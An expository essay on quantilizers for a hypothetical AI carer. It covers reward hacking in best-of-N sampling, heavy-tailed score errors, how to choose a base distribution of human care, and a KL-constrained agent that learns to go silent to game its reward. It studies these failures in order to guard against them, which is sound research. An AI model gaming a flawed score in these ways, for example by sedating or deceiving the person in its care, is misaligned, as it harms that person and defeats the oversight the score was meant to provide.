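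Armstrong also considered choosing among all actions whose score is within some percentage of the highest. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. In the carer example, the actions within 10 percent of the top score are sedation and bliss.

His more promising idea is to make sure some safe action scores well, and then cap the score at about that level. If the old man's score can't go above 7, family visits, the reunion, sedation and bliss all tie. An AI that breaks ties in proportion to the base probabilities would sedate him about 7 percent of the time, however small q was. Its average hidden cost would be about 6.9, compared with 149.5 for the uncapped score at q = 0.01. The man would still be worse off than under imitation. A cap of 5 would lower the average hidden cost to about 2.8, the same as the best choice of q. So a cap works like a lower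 limit on q, and choosing it takes similar knowledge about where the harm begins.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Score | Real goal | What a maximizer did |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
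| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far forward it leans | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played the Mountain Car games, produced the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. The quantilizers were small neural networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01.

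The quantilizers beat the maximizers in every task but seldom beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The Hopper result makes sense because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better ones. Forward lean is a reasonable sign of progress when people are steering the robot, but not when the robot does nothing except lean. In Pinball, the one task with a theoretical guarantee, lowering q did not clearly raise even the points in the game, possibly because there were so few demonstrations. The top hundredth of 380 games is about four games, and a network trained on so few can easily miss the intended distribution. These were small networks on toy problems, so the results are weak evidence of how well a modern system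 would do. They do suggest that quantilizing easily beats maximizing when the score is bad, but that it beats imitation only if the score accurately reflects differences between people.

### Light and heavy tails

An action's score is U = V + X, where V is its real effect on welfare and X is the error. A high score can come from a good action, a large error, or some of each. The typical source of the highest scores depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors practically never occur in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, but they occasionally occur in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as the distribution of wealth.

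In this invented example, real welfare and the error in the score both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The figures are the average real welfare of the actions an AI keeps, in standard deviations above the average for human carers. In the last column, one action in a thousand, whether good or bad, mistakenly gets 100 extra points.

| q | Bell-curve errors only | With rare huge errors |
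|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed errors, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in welfare, however small q is. The rare mistakes barely matter at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.001 they account for every action the AI keeps, and people are no better off than under imitation.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of both kinds. They considered the average of V among all actions that score above a threshold, which are essentially the actions a quantilizer keeps. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential curve, and there is no limit to how good an action can be, this average grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of real welfare, the average falls back to its value without selection.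 Both theorems assume that an action's error is independent of how good it is. They also note that a score with an upper limit avoids the problem of heavy tails, which is another argument for Armstrong's cap.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers only. With bell-curve errors, the correlation shrinks toward zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal limited to a fixed range, it eventually reaches zero, and further selection then neither helps nor hurts. With errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the correlation can become negative, so that the highest scorers are worse than those just below them. This happens because a bad action needs a larger error than a good one to pass the cutoff for top scorers, and under a power law, larger errors overshoot by more.

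They also offer a rough rule for heavy tails. If the score's overall correlation with the goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is about the top 14 percent. Using q = 0.1 would require a correlation of about 0.995, and a mood questionnaire is very unlikely to track a person's welfare that closely.

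Falling back to the human average would be a fairly mild failure. The carer example is much worse because its errors are linked to the harm. Sedation and bliss are harmful because they leave the man unable to object, and his inability to object also inflates their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse actions have heavier-tailed errors, and the average outcome becomes infinitely bad as selection increases. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that even bell-curve errors can make selection worse than choosing at random if the errors vary most among bad actions. In one of their simulated failures, the score still ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly.

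Kwa and colleagues found some evidence about which kind of tail real scores have by examining two reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores from one model roughly followed a bell curve. Tests on random strings of text also pointed to light tails, though one was ambiguous. This is encouraging, but they measured the scores rather than the errors, and they think independence probably fails in practice. They also warn that future rewards could have heavy tails because so many real-world quantities do. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommendation example, the errors did appear to be heavy-tailed, because the system changed the user. An AI with lasting influence over someone's life would change that person far more than a chatbot that answers one question.

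### Where best-of-N turns bad

*Best-of-N* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that a flawed score can make its results worse. With N = 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1 percent of the ranking, compared with 64 percent for a quantilizer with q = 1/64.

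Gui and colleagues measured how often the chosen answer was correct as N grew. The table shows the clearest failures they found and one ordinary case for comparison.

| Reward model and task | Best N | Loss of accuracy after that |
|---|---:|---|
| Tulu, mathematics | 64 | 0.5 points by N = 256, within chance |
| Tulu, mathematics, scoring answers without the questions | 4 | 6.0 points by N = 256 |
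| Eurus, programming | 2 | 5.9 points by N = 32 |
| Nemotron, programming | 1 | 7.6 points by N = 32 |
| Starling, programming | 1 | 16.5 points by N = 32 |
| InternLM2, programming | 1 | 17.1 points by N = 32 |

Such failures were uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top eighth of answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. But these tests stopped at N = 32, and a fault confined to the top thousandth of answers hardly affects the results until N is near a thousand.

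*From Curiosity to Caution* tested values of N up to 512 and found declines on all three tasks. With a small language model and an openly available reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent. On harder and more varied reasoning problems, it peaked at 17.3 percent, then fell to 1.7 percent. The reward model tended to favor long, elaborate answers, and one wrong solution to a problem about laundry outscored 99.8 percent of the others.

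*From Curiosity to Caution* lowered the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical answers, which raised the final accuracy on the school problems to 81.1 percent. On the harder set, the best method ignored the reward model and chose the most typical-looking answer, which was right 22.1 percent of the time at N = 512. When a score is bad enough, staying close to ordinary behavior works better than using the score, much as imitation beat most of Carey's quantilizers.

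A formula from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, helps explain why the peak can come so early or so late. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few draws, the higher average matters most and selection helps. With many draws the wider spread matters most, because the very highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

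N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

If the averages differ by 2 and the spreads by 1, N* is about 7. If the spreads differ by only 0.5, N* is about 3,000. So a modest error in estimating how much the scores of bad actions vary could change the safe amount of selection several hundredfold. The same reasoning applies to a carer AI if harmful help is more variable than good help. This seems likely, because harmful help includes both obvious neglect and very pleasant sedation.

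According to the theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true quality can follow four patterns as N grows: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because it turns at most once, someone who can measure true quality on a sample of cases can search for the peak and stop there. In one test, the score was wrong only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. From about N = 50, a tuned method that sometimes chose lower-scoring answers achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than best-of-N.

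Softer selection doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that increasing N also favors actions with overoptimistic scores in models that control robots. With N fixed at 75, choosing actions at random, weighted toward high scores, helped only modestly, and no single weighting was best for both safety and task completion.

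### Discarding the very top

Discarding the top 1 percent of the ranking greatly improved the result in the carer example because the worst errors were there. Taylor's guarantee doesn't justify this cut, since it assumes no knowledge of where the harm is. At q = 0.1, the cut raises the cost bound from about 22.0 to 24.4 and lowers the average score from 8.20 to 8.11, so someone without that knowledge would be making both slightly worse for no reason.

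But designers chose the score, and they can often guess how an action might get a high score without improving welfare. Discarding the top-scoring actions also does little harm when the guess is wrong. In the earlier case with bell-curve errors, where the top actions really are the best, discarding the top 1 percent at q = 0.1 lowers average welfare from 1.24 to 1.17. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for protection against sedation and bliss. The cut doesn't help in Armstrong's second picture, though, because the actions just below the top are harmful too.

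If the designers knew exactly how welfare and errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, with no need for random choice. But small mistakes about those distributions can change the calculated percentile a great deal, as the formula for N* suggests.

It is better to look at the top of the ranking before deciding where to cut. Gui and colleagues did this for best-of-N. They checked whether the highest-scoring answers in one half of their data were worse than average, and limited N where they were. In the six combinations where this happened, the limit raised accuracy on the other half by about 9 points compared with always using N = 32. A simpler check, how often the score ranked pairs correctly, predicted almost as well where a limit would help.

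The same could be done for care, even for an action as rare as permanent bliss, which carers choose once in 10,000 cases. An AI with a good model of human carers could generate 30,000 possible actions, which would include permanent bliss about 95 percent of the time. People would need to read only the few with the highest scores. They would recognize permanent bliss at once, and they would probably not object to a phone call to the man's daughter at 9:07.

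## Which human caretaking to sample from

There is no single distribution of human caretaking behavior, so before an AI can quantilize over one, someone has to decide whose behavior counts, whether to exclude abuses that everyone condemns, how much care makes up one action, and what the carers are assumed to know and be able to do. MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify the action distribution. The bound on the quantilizer's harm is a multiple of the harm the chosen carers do, so a careless choice can make the bound worthless.

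### How much harm human care contains

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Abuse of older people* (2024) defines abuse as an act or a failure to act that harms or distresses an older person within a relationship of trust. It reports that about one in six people aged 60 or over experienced abuse outside institutions in the past year, and that 64.2 percent of staff in nursing homes and other institutions admitted committing abuse in the past year.

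| Type of abuse in the past year | Reported by older people in the community | Reported by residents of institutions or their relatives | Admitted by staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychological | 11.6% | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| Physical | 2.6% | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| Financial | 6.8% | 13.8% | No estimate |
| Neglect | 4.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Sexual | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The institutional figures, from *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018), are rough. Only four studies, covering 1,405 staff, gave an overall rate, with a plausible range of 53 to 74 percent. For psychological abuse reported by residents, the range is 6 to 79 percent. The true rates could well be higher, since Yon and colleagues cite an estimate that as much as 80 percent of abuse goes unreported, and the surveys included only residents who could think clearly and communicate.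 The United Nations (2025) still cites the staff figure and says that many countries lack reliable data.

These figures also leave out much of the physical restraint of residents, such as with belts or bed rails, because the review excluded studies that looked only at restraint. *Variation of the Occurrence of Physical Restraint Use in the Long-Term Care* collected 24 studies and found a median rate of 26.4 percent.

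Under the cost bound, a harmful share r of human behavior can rise to at most r/q, but whether it does depends on the score. Suppose carers steal from the old man on 2 percent of their visits, and q = 0.1:

| Where the score ranks visits with a theft | Share of the AI's visits with a theft |
|---|---:|
| At the top | 20% |
| Evenly through the ranking | 2% |
| At the bottom | 0% |

A score based on the man's mood would put most insults, blows and neglect near the bottom, because they make people miserable. For these harms, the AI would probably be safer than the carers it learned from. But theft could score well, because a thief who wants to keep coming back has a reason to be charming, and the victim may never find out. So the total amount of abuse matters less than the amount that scores well, which the official figures don't show separately.

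### Whose care

Including everyone's behavior would provide the most data, but most people who know of a lonely old man do nothing for him. If 5 percent of them would help and the rest would not, an AI with q = 0.1 would still do nothing half the time. Even people with a recognized illness often go untreated. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the clinical researcher Nicholas Jacobson says that the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. The distribution therefore has to be limited at least to people who have taken on the job of caring for someone.

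Sampling from parents would probably make taking over the old man's affairs far more common than the 0.99 percent in the carer example, even though the gap in power between an AI and a person resembles the gap between a parent and a small child. Parents decide when a child sleeps and whom it meets, and this is acceptable partly because the child will outgrow it, whereas the old man won't outgrow the AI.

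Professional carers have training, keep records and look after adults, but nearly two thirds of them admit to abuse.

Designers could also sample from carers whom the recipients later endorsed. This comes closest to kindness on humans' own terms, but people with severe dementia can't endorse anyone, so the sample would provide little information about how to care for them. Approval also has the same faults here as it had when used as a score. If the designers keep the half of carers with the most approval, and the AI then picks from the top tenth of their actions by approval, the combined selection can be about as strong as q = 0.05. It would be safer to choose the carers by approval and rank their actions by something else.

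*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model to continue a text that introduces its writer as a good person with a certain task. But the model might produce a writer who merely thinks he is good. Many of the staff who admitted abuse probably think they are good too.

### Exemplary carers or ordinary ones

The developers of Therabot, a mental health chatbot built at Dartmouth, faced this choice. They first trained it on hundreds of thousands of online conversations between people supporting one another, as its developer recalls in the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), they hoped it would learn to be supportive. When they told it they felt depressed, it answered that it wasn't sure it wanted to get out of bed and that it wanted its life to be over. They then switched to transcripts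 of educational psychotherapy footage, and the next version answered the same message with "Mm hmm, go on."

The ordinary conversations were plentiful but full of despair, and the chatbot picked up a therapist's mannerism from the professional ones. Good material took far more work. Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*, reports that over 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours developing Therabot. The chatbot reduced symptoms in a trial, though Michael Heinz, the study's first author, stressed that much work remains before generative AI can treat people. Therabot wasn't a quantilizer, so its history is evidence only about what to imitate.

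The case for sampling from exemplary carers is that they lower the base cost. Suppose they sedate the old man and take over his affairs a tenth as often as ordinary carers, never use permanent bliss, and make routine visits in place of these actions. The base cost then falls from about 2.2 to 0.12, and quantilizing at q = 0.1 guarantees a value of about 6.6, compared with 4.2 for imitating the same carers. With ordinary carers, quantilizing at q = 0.1 guaranteed a much lower value than imitation did.

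One drawback of sampling from exemplary carers is that there are few of them. If designers study 1,000 of their visits and see no sedation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), and quantilizing at q = 0.1 could raise that to 3 percent. With a million ordinary visits, designers could estimate the rates of much rarer events, though learning the distribution from those visits is a separate problem.

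The other drawback is that whoever picks the exemplary carers also decides what good care is. They have no settled international standard to guide them. WHO's *Webinar* (2026) introduced a draft of the first global standards for long-term care, which was open for comment until October 30, 2026. Practice also varies widely. In the review of restraint, the median rate was 15 percent in two Spanish studies, 42 percent in eight Dutch ones and 52 percent in a single Finnish one. Some of this variation may reflect how researchers measured restraint, since studies based on records tended to find more restraint than studies based on standardized scales and interviews.

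Suppose an AI manages a care home and its score credits restraint with preventing falls. At q = 0.5, it could restrain up to 30 percent of residents if it sampled from homes like the Spanish ones, and all of them if it sampled from homes like the Finnish one. Sampling from exemplary carers would prevent this if the people who chose them disapproved of restraint. But a panel that cared most about safety might choose the homes with the fewest falls, and so make restraint the norm.

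Standards also change over time. In the middle of the twentieth century, most American doctors kept cancer diagnoses from their patients and thought this was kind. Suppose one doctor in ten told the truth, and an AI at the time sampled from all doctors with q = 0.1. If its score reflected what patients later said they had wanted, and most had wanted to know, the AI could have told every patient. But if a panel had instead chosen doctors who were exemplary by the standards of the day, and none of them told patients, truth-telling would have had a base probability of zero, and no score could have led the AI to do it.

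A broad distribution thus includes the minority who may turn out to be right, but the AI finds them only if its score is good. If the score had been based on the patient's mood that day, the same AI would have hidden every diagnosis. A distribution built from available evidence may also be less broad than it seems. Another review, *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, covers 35 studies, of which 12 came from Germany and the Netherlands and only three from China.

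Narrow selection is easiest to defend when it excludes acts whose condemnation is widespread and stable, such as hitting or robbing a patient. This favors a compromise in which designers start with a broad distribution and remove a short list of abuses.

### Removing known abuses

When designers remove actions with a total base probability of m, each remaining probability grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m). The cost bound becomes:

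(base cost − the removed actions' share of it) / (q × (1 − m))

Suppose the designers of the old man's AI ban sedation and taking over his affairs. This removes 2.99 percent of the base distribution and 1.198 of the base cost of 2.198. At q = 0.1, the bound falls from 21.98 to 10.31. The AI now arranges the reunion about 82 percent of the time and family visits about 17 percent, and its value rises from −11.8 to about −2.5. All the remaining harm comes from permanent bliss, which the designers didn't think to ban and which is now 3 percent more likely. Banning it too would raise the value to about 7.8.

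A ban on known abuses helps considerably, and it weakens the guarantee only slightly if it removes only a small part of human behavior. If the designers removed half of everything carers do, the remaining actions could be up to 20 times as likely as under the original distribution, instead of up to 10 times. That would be worth doing only if the removed half contained most of the harm.

Writing the list is difficult. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), a paper on training agents without letting them do anything dangerous, notes that designers can specify the unsafe actions for every situation by hand in simple environments, but that this becomes impractical in complex ones. Care is complex in this sense. Sedation can be a kindness to a dying man in pain, but it is abuse if the reason is that he is noisy. *Definition and Measurement of Physical and Chemical Restraint in Long-Term Care* is an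 entire systematic review of how researchers define and measure restraint, including restraint by drugs.

What replaces a banned action also matters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several methods. One lets the agent choose only from permitted actions, much as the calculation above does. Another substitutes a different permitted action, chosen at random or fixed in advance, which for the old man might be sitting and talking with him. A third replaces each banned action with the nearest permitted one, which makes actions at the limit of what is allowed disproportionately common. If the rule for the old man set a maximum dose of sedative, every overdose in the human data would become the maximum dose. If a higher dose also made him seem more content, the AI might give him the maximum 20 percent of the time.

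### A sentence, a visit or a year

The abuse figures describe people over a year, so they can't be used directly as the base probability of an action. Suppose a care worker makes 20,000 small choices a year over 4,000 visits to residents. Suppose also that each of the 64.2 percent who admit abuse commits six abusive acts a year, all on different visits. The average worker then commits just under four abusive acts a year.

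| What counts as one action | Share of human actions that include abuse | Upper limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A small choice, such as what to say next | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| A visit | 0.1% | 1% |
| A year of care | 64% | 100% |

Small actions look much safer in this table, but there are more of them, so in every row the bound still allows the AI up to ten times the human total, or about 39 abusive acts a year. This assumes that harms simply add up and that one choice doesn't affect the next, which is often false in care. A caretaker who turns down one invitation on the old man's behalf is doing something ordinary, but doing so every time for a year isolates him.

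A year of care is long enough to show such a pattern and to tell whether he has become less lonely. But a worker provides only one example a year, compared with 20,000 small choices, and few years of care are free of harm. In his experiments, Carey treated an agent's entire way of playing a game as one action, which is easier when a game is short. For everyday care, a visit may be a reasonable compromise, because visits are common enough to provide plenty of data, and the man and his family can judge whether one went well.

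### What the carer knows and can do

The AI will know things that no human visitor knows, and it can use much of this knowledge to rank actions without changing the base distribution. If visitors often bring cake, but the AI knows from blood tests that the man is diabetic, it can give cake a low score while still choosing among things visitors do. The danger is that the AI will choose an ordinary action because of a highly unusual effect it would have, as with the phone call at 9:07.

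Designers might instead ask what a human carer would do with the AI's knowledge and powers. There are no data for the greatest powers, because nobody has had them. Evidence on smaller differences in power isn't reassuring. WHO lists dependence on others among the risk factors for abuse, and residents of institutions report every type of abuse in the first table about two to five times as often as older people in the community. This doesn't prove that power causes abuse, because residents are often frailer and the estimates are poor, but it gives no reason to assume that carers with far more power would do as little harm as ordinary visitors.

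*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern about asking a language model to imagine someone "good and extremely capable". The model might imagine a biologist whose very beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

If only one carer in 1,000 fits some description, an action can be up to 1,000 times as common among those who fit it as among carers in general, so sampling only from them can weaken the safety guarantee by the same factor. Permanent bliss, with a base probability of 0.0001, could then account for a tenth of what these carers do, and an AI that quantilizes over their behavior with q = 0.1 could choose it every time. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, applied this reasoning to language models. Giving a model a prompt that humans would rarely write is like quantilizing with a very small q, so any guarantee based on ordinary human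 text becomes very weak. A description that reliably picks out safer people would still help, but we would need separate evidence that it does so.

The description of the carer can also be too specific. If it specifies one particular person, her mood and everything she knows, her next action may be nearly certain, and a quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose from. Leaving the carer unspecified preserves the differences between people that make selection useful.

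### Help that no human could give

Suppose the old man has a fatal disease, and the AI could cure it overnight by a method that no human could carry out. The cure has a base probability of zero, so the AI will never use it, whatever the value of q. If no human could put him into permanent bliss either, the AI would never do that, for the same reason. Quantilizing excludes any action that humans never take, whether it would be very kind or horrific.

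Even a small exception would undo the guarantee, because Carey's point about actions with a base probability of zero applies here too, and the possible loss has no limit. The AI's only evidence about hidden harm comes from the human demonstrations, which contain no information about actions nobody has taken.

A tiny base probability for the cure, such as a language model might assign, is hardly better than zero. If the probability is one in a trillion, then at q = 0.1 the AI uses the cure one time in 100 billion. To use it reliably, the AI would need a q of about one in a trillion, and it would then choose any equally rare horror with a higher score over the cure.

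Designers could make the cure count as ordinary by describing it more broadly, as medicine that makes people well, since human carers often give people that. But carers also often give people something to relieve their distress, and that description covers permanent bliss. Whoever writes the descriptions would be deciding which new actions count as familiar, and the cost bound doesn't help with that decision.

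They could also ask what carers would do if they had the cure. Nearly all would presumably use it, as doctors used antibiotics once these became available. There is no comparable history of people being trusted with a machine for permanent bliss. It therefore seems more defensible to imagine giving a human the AI's powers one at a time, where there is a close precedent, than all at once.

A slower approach is for the AI to develop the treatment, test it, publish the results and let doctors and patients decide, as human researchers do. It could do this on a much larger scale than any human team. But the old man might die while he waited, and an AI that only samples what a good person would do is very unlikely to solve hard scientific problems, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out.

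The ban on unprecedented help matters little for an assistant with roughly human skills, but if an AI could end most disease, the ban could prevent it from saving millions of lives a year. People could still authorize particular cures as exceptions after testing them, but the cost bound doesn't cover anything outside the base distribution, so the protection would come from the tests and from patients' consent.

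## Learning the distribution from data

So far we have assumed that the AI knows exactly how often human carers take each action. A real AI would have only a model of carers' behavior, learned from records of what people do, and the cost bound would be relative to that model instead of to the real carers.

Suppose the old man is a widower, and one human carer in a million would phone him pretending to be his dead wife. An AI could do this convincingly, and he would seem very content afterwards, so the call ranks near the top. In the AI's model, the probability of the call is one in ten thousand, perhaps because the training data included films.

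Let m be the factor by which the model overstates an action's true probability B(a). The model's figure is then m × B(a), and a quantilizer multiplies that figure by at most 1/q, so

P(a) ≤ (m/q) × B(a)

In this case m is 100, so at q = 0.1 the AI may make the call up to 1,000 times as often as human carers do. Among a million widowers, human carers would make one such call and the AI up to 1,000. Designers who trusted the original bound would have expected at most ten such calls from the AI.

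A larger q doesn't solve the problem. Even at q = 1, when the AI just imitates its model, it makes the call 100 times as often as people do. If no human carer would ever make it, m is infinite, and human behavior sets no limit.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. It adjusts a predictive model to give high probability to what people actually did. Suppose carers never make the call but a model gives it a probability of 1 percent. Everything carers do then loses 1 percent of its probability, which raises the usual measure of error (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) by only about 0.01. Yet a quantilizer at q = 0.01 could make the call every time.

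Designers can catch some of these errors by sampling from the model and reading the highest-scoring actions, the same check that would reveal permanent bliss. But this check covers only the situations they think to try.

### Why more data may not help

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) is about situations that nobody has seen before. It analyzes an idealized predictor that considers every hypothesis about human behavior that a computer program can express. The predictor gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the record and to those with shorter programs.

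Two hypotheses could describe the old man's carers. In the first, they keep behaving as they always have. In the second, they do so until the first week-long power cut, and from then on they do whatever makes him seem most content. If there has never been a week-long power cut, both hypotheses fit the record equally well. The second needs a longer program, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. With 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first.

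The predictor is right to keep the second hypothesis, because its data don't show what carers do in a long power cut. But an agent trying to raise a score can wait for a power cut and then behave as the second hypothesis predicts, even if no real carer would. "Do whatever scores highest" is also a short instruction, so including it reduces the hypothesis's weight only slightly.

More records of ordinary weeks don't change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, since both predict those weeks equally well. More data helps only as the simple events that have never happened run out, which Cohen and colleagues proved happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

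### The teacher who stopped talking

Developers often restrain a language model during reinforcement learning by limiting its *KL divergence* from the original model. To calculate this, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the original model's, and average it over the new model's outputs. Cohen and colleagues tested how well such a limit works when the original model only approximates human behavior.

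One experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent's total divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 over a whole conversation.

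With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a budget of 10, it used almost the whole budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded. Silence was improbable at the start, but after a few empty replies the model predicted more of them, so the agent could continue while using almost none of its budget. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence became no rarer, and with a budget of 20 it became more common.

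A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than its budget allowed, even though it stayed within the budget as measured against the model. Another language model, used as a judge, chose the original teacher in about 85 percent of comparisons with the budget-10 agent and 89 percent with the budget-20 agent.

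Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They didn't confirm that the highest-scoring behavior is generally simple, which their theory also needs. Still, a carer that learns to ignore a lonely man because it scores higher when he is silent than when he complains would be a recognizable failure.

### An average limit and a limit on every action

A quantilizer at q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its base distribution, the natural logarithm of 10. It also can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, which is a stricter limit. A limit on KL divergence, which is an average, allows an agent to make one action vastly more likely if it behaves normally the rest of the time. The table compares the two limits for a single harmful action, assuming that the base distribution is accurate.

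| How often human carers do it | Maximum for a quantilizer at q = 0.1 | Maximum with an average divergence of 2.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | about 32% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | about 20% |

When the action becomes a hundred times rarer among human carers, the quantilizer's maximum probability of taking it also falls a hundredfold, but the other agent's falls only from 32 to 20 percent. Both limits exclude actions with a base probability of exactly zero.

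The proof by Cohen and colleagues is therefore less alarming for an AI that quantilizes mildly and only once. If the hypothesis about the power cut has a millionth of the model's weight, the behavior it adds has a probability of at most about one in 100,000 at q = 0.1. Other strange hypotheses have some weight too, so the total risk is larger. But the AI would reliably follow one of them only if q were tiny or it made many choices in a row. A budget of 10, the smaller one in the experiment, corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000.

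A LessWrong discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* returned to the problem of help that no human could give. One commenter thought that anyone who can extend a reward to new situations can probably extend normal behavior to them too, though normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. The reply was that rewards extend further, since curing malaria, for example, would clearly be good even if the steps were unlike anything a person might do. This seems right for malaria but less so for looking after someone, where people care a great deal about how their carer treats them.

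Another comment compared the silent teacher to images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested checking that behavior looks normal in summary as well as word by word. Once the silence had begun, each further empty reply was likely, but a summary such as "the teacher ignores the student" would immediately look odd.

Cohen is not pessimistic about imitation without selection. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction and explain why they think each fails. On this view, the danger comes from optimizing against an imitator, which a quantilizer does to a limited degree.

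### How well models predict human sharing

The size of m for real models is an empirical question. Much of the evidence about helping comes from games with money. In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. People give away about 28 percent of the sum on average.

Language models tend to predict more generosity than that. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models*, gave four chatbots the instructions from 106 such experiments in 12 countries and asked them to predict what people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly predicted selfish, equal and fully altruistic choices, but they underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism. The other two chatbots did not reproduce even this general pattern. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans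 balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 predicted too much generosity in 74 of 94 experiments.

Models that play the game themselves are generous too. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that most of the eight models they tested usually split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen leaned toward self-interest. Gemini was far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

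Models can also err toward selfishness. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can reject the first player's offer, which leaves both with nothing. *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some models were close to pure self-interest, some were close to people, and some offered more than half. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass, and people often pass for several turns. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took the money almost every time at most points in the game.

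Models also portray people as too alike. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human data from economic games and personality surveys. The table gives averages over nine tasks for four of the models.

| Model | Spread of responses, as a share of the human spread | Error in the average response, in human standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
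| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, came closest to matching the variety of real human responses, though it was among the worst of the 20 at predicting individuals' responses.

The missing variety weakens selection. Suppose the scores of carers' actions follow a bell curve, and a model matches their average but has only 53% of their spread. The top tenth of the model's actions then starts about where the top quarter of real actions starts, and an AI sampling from that top tenth improves on imitation by only about half as much as it would with an accurate model.

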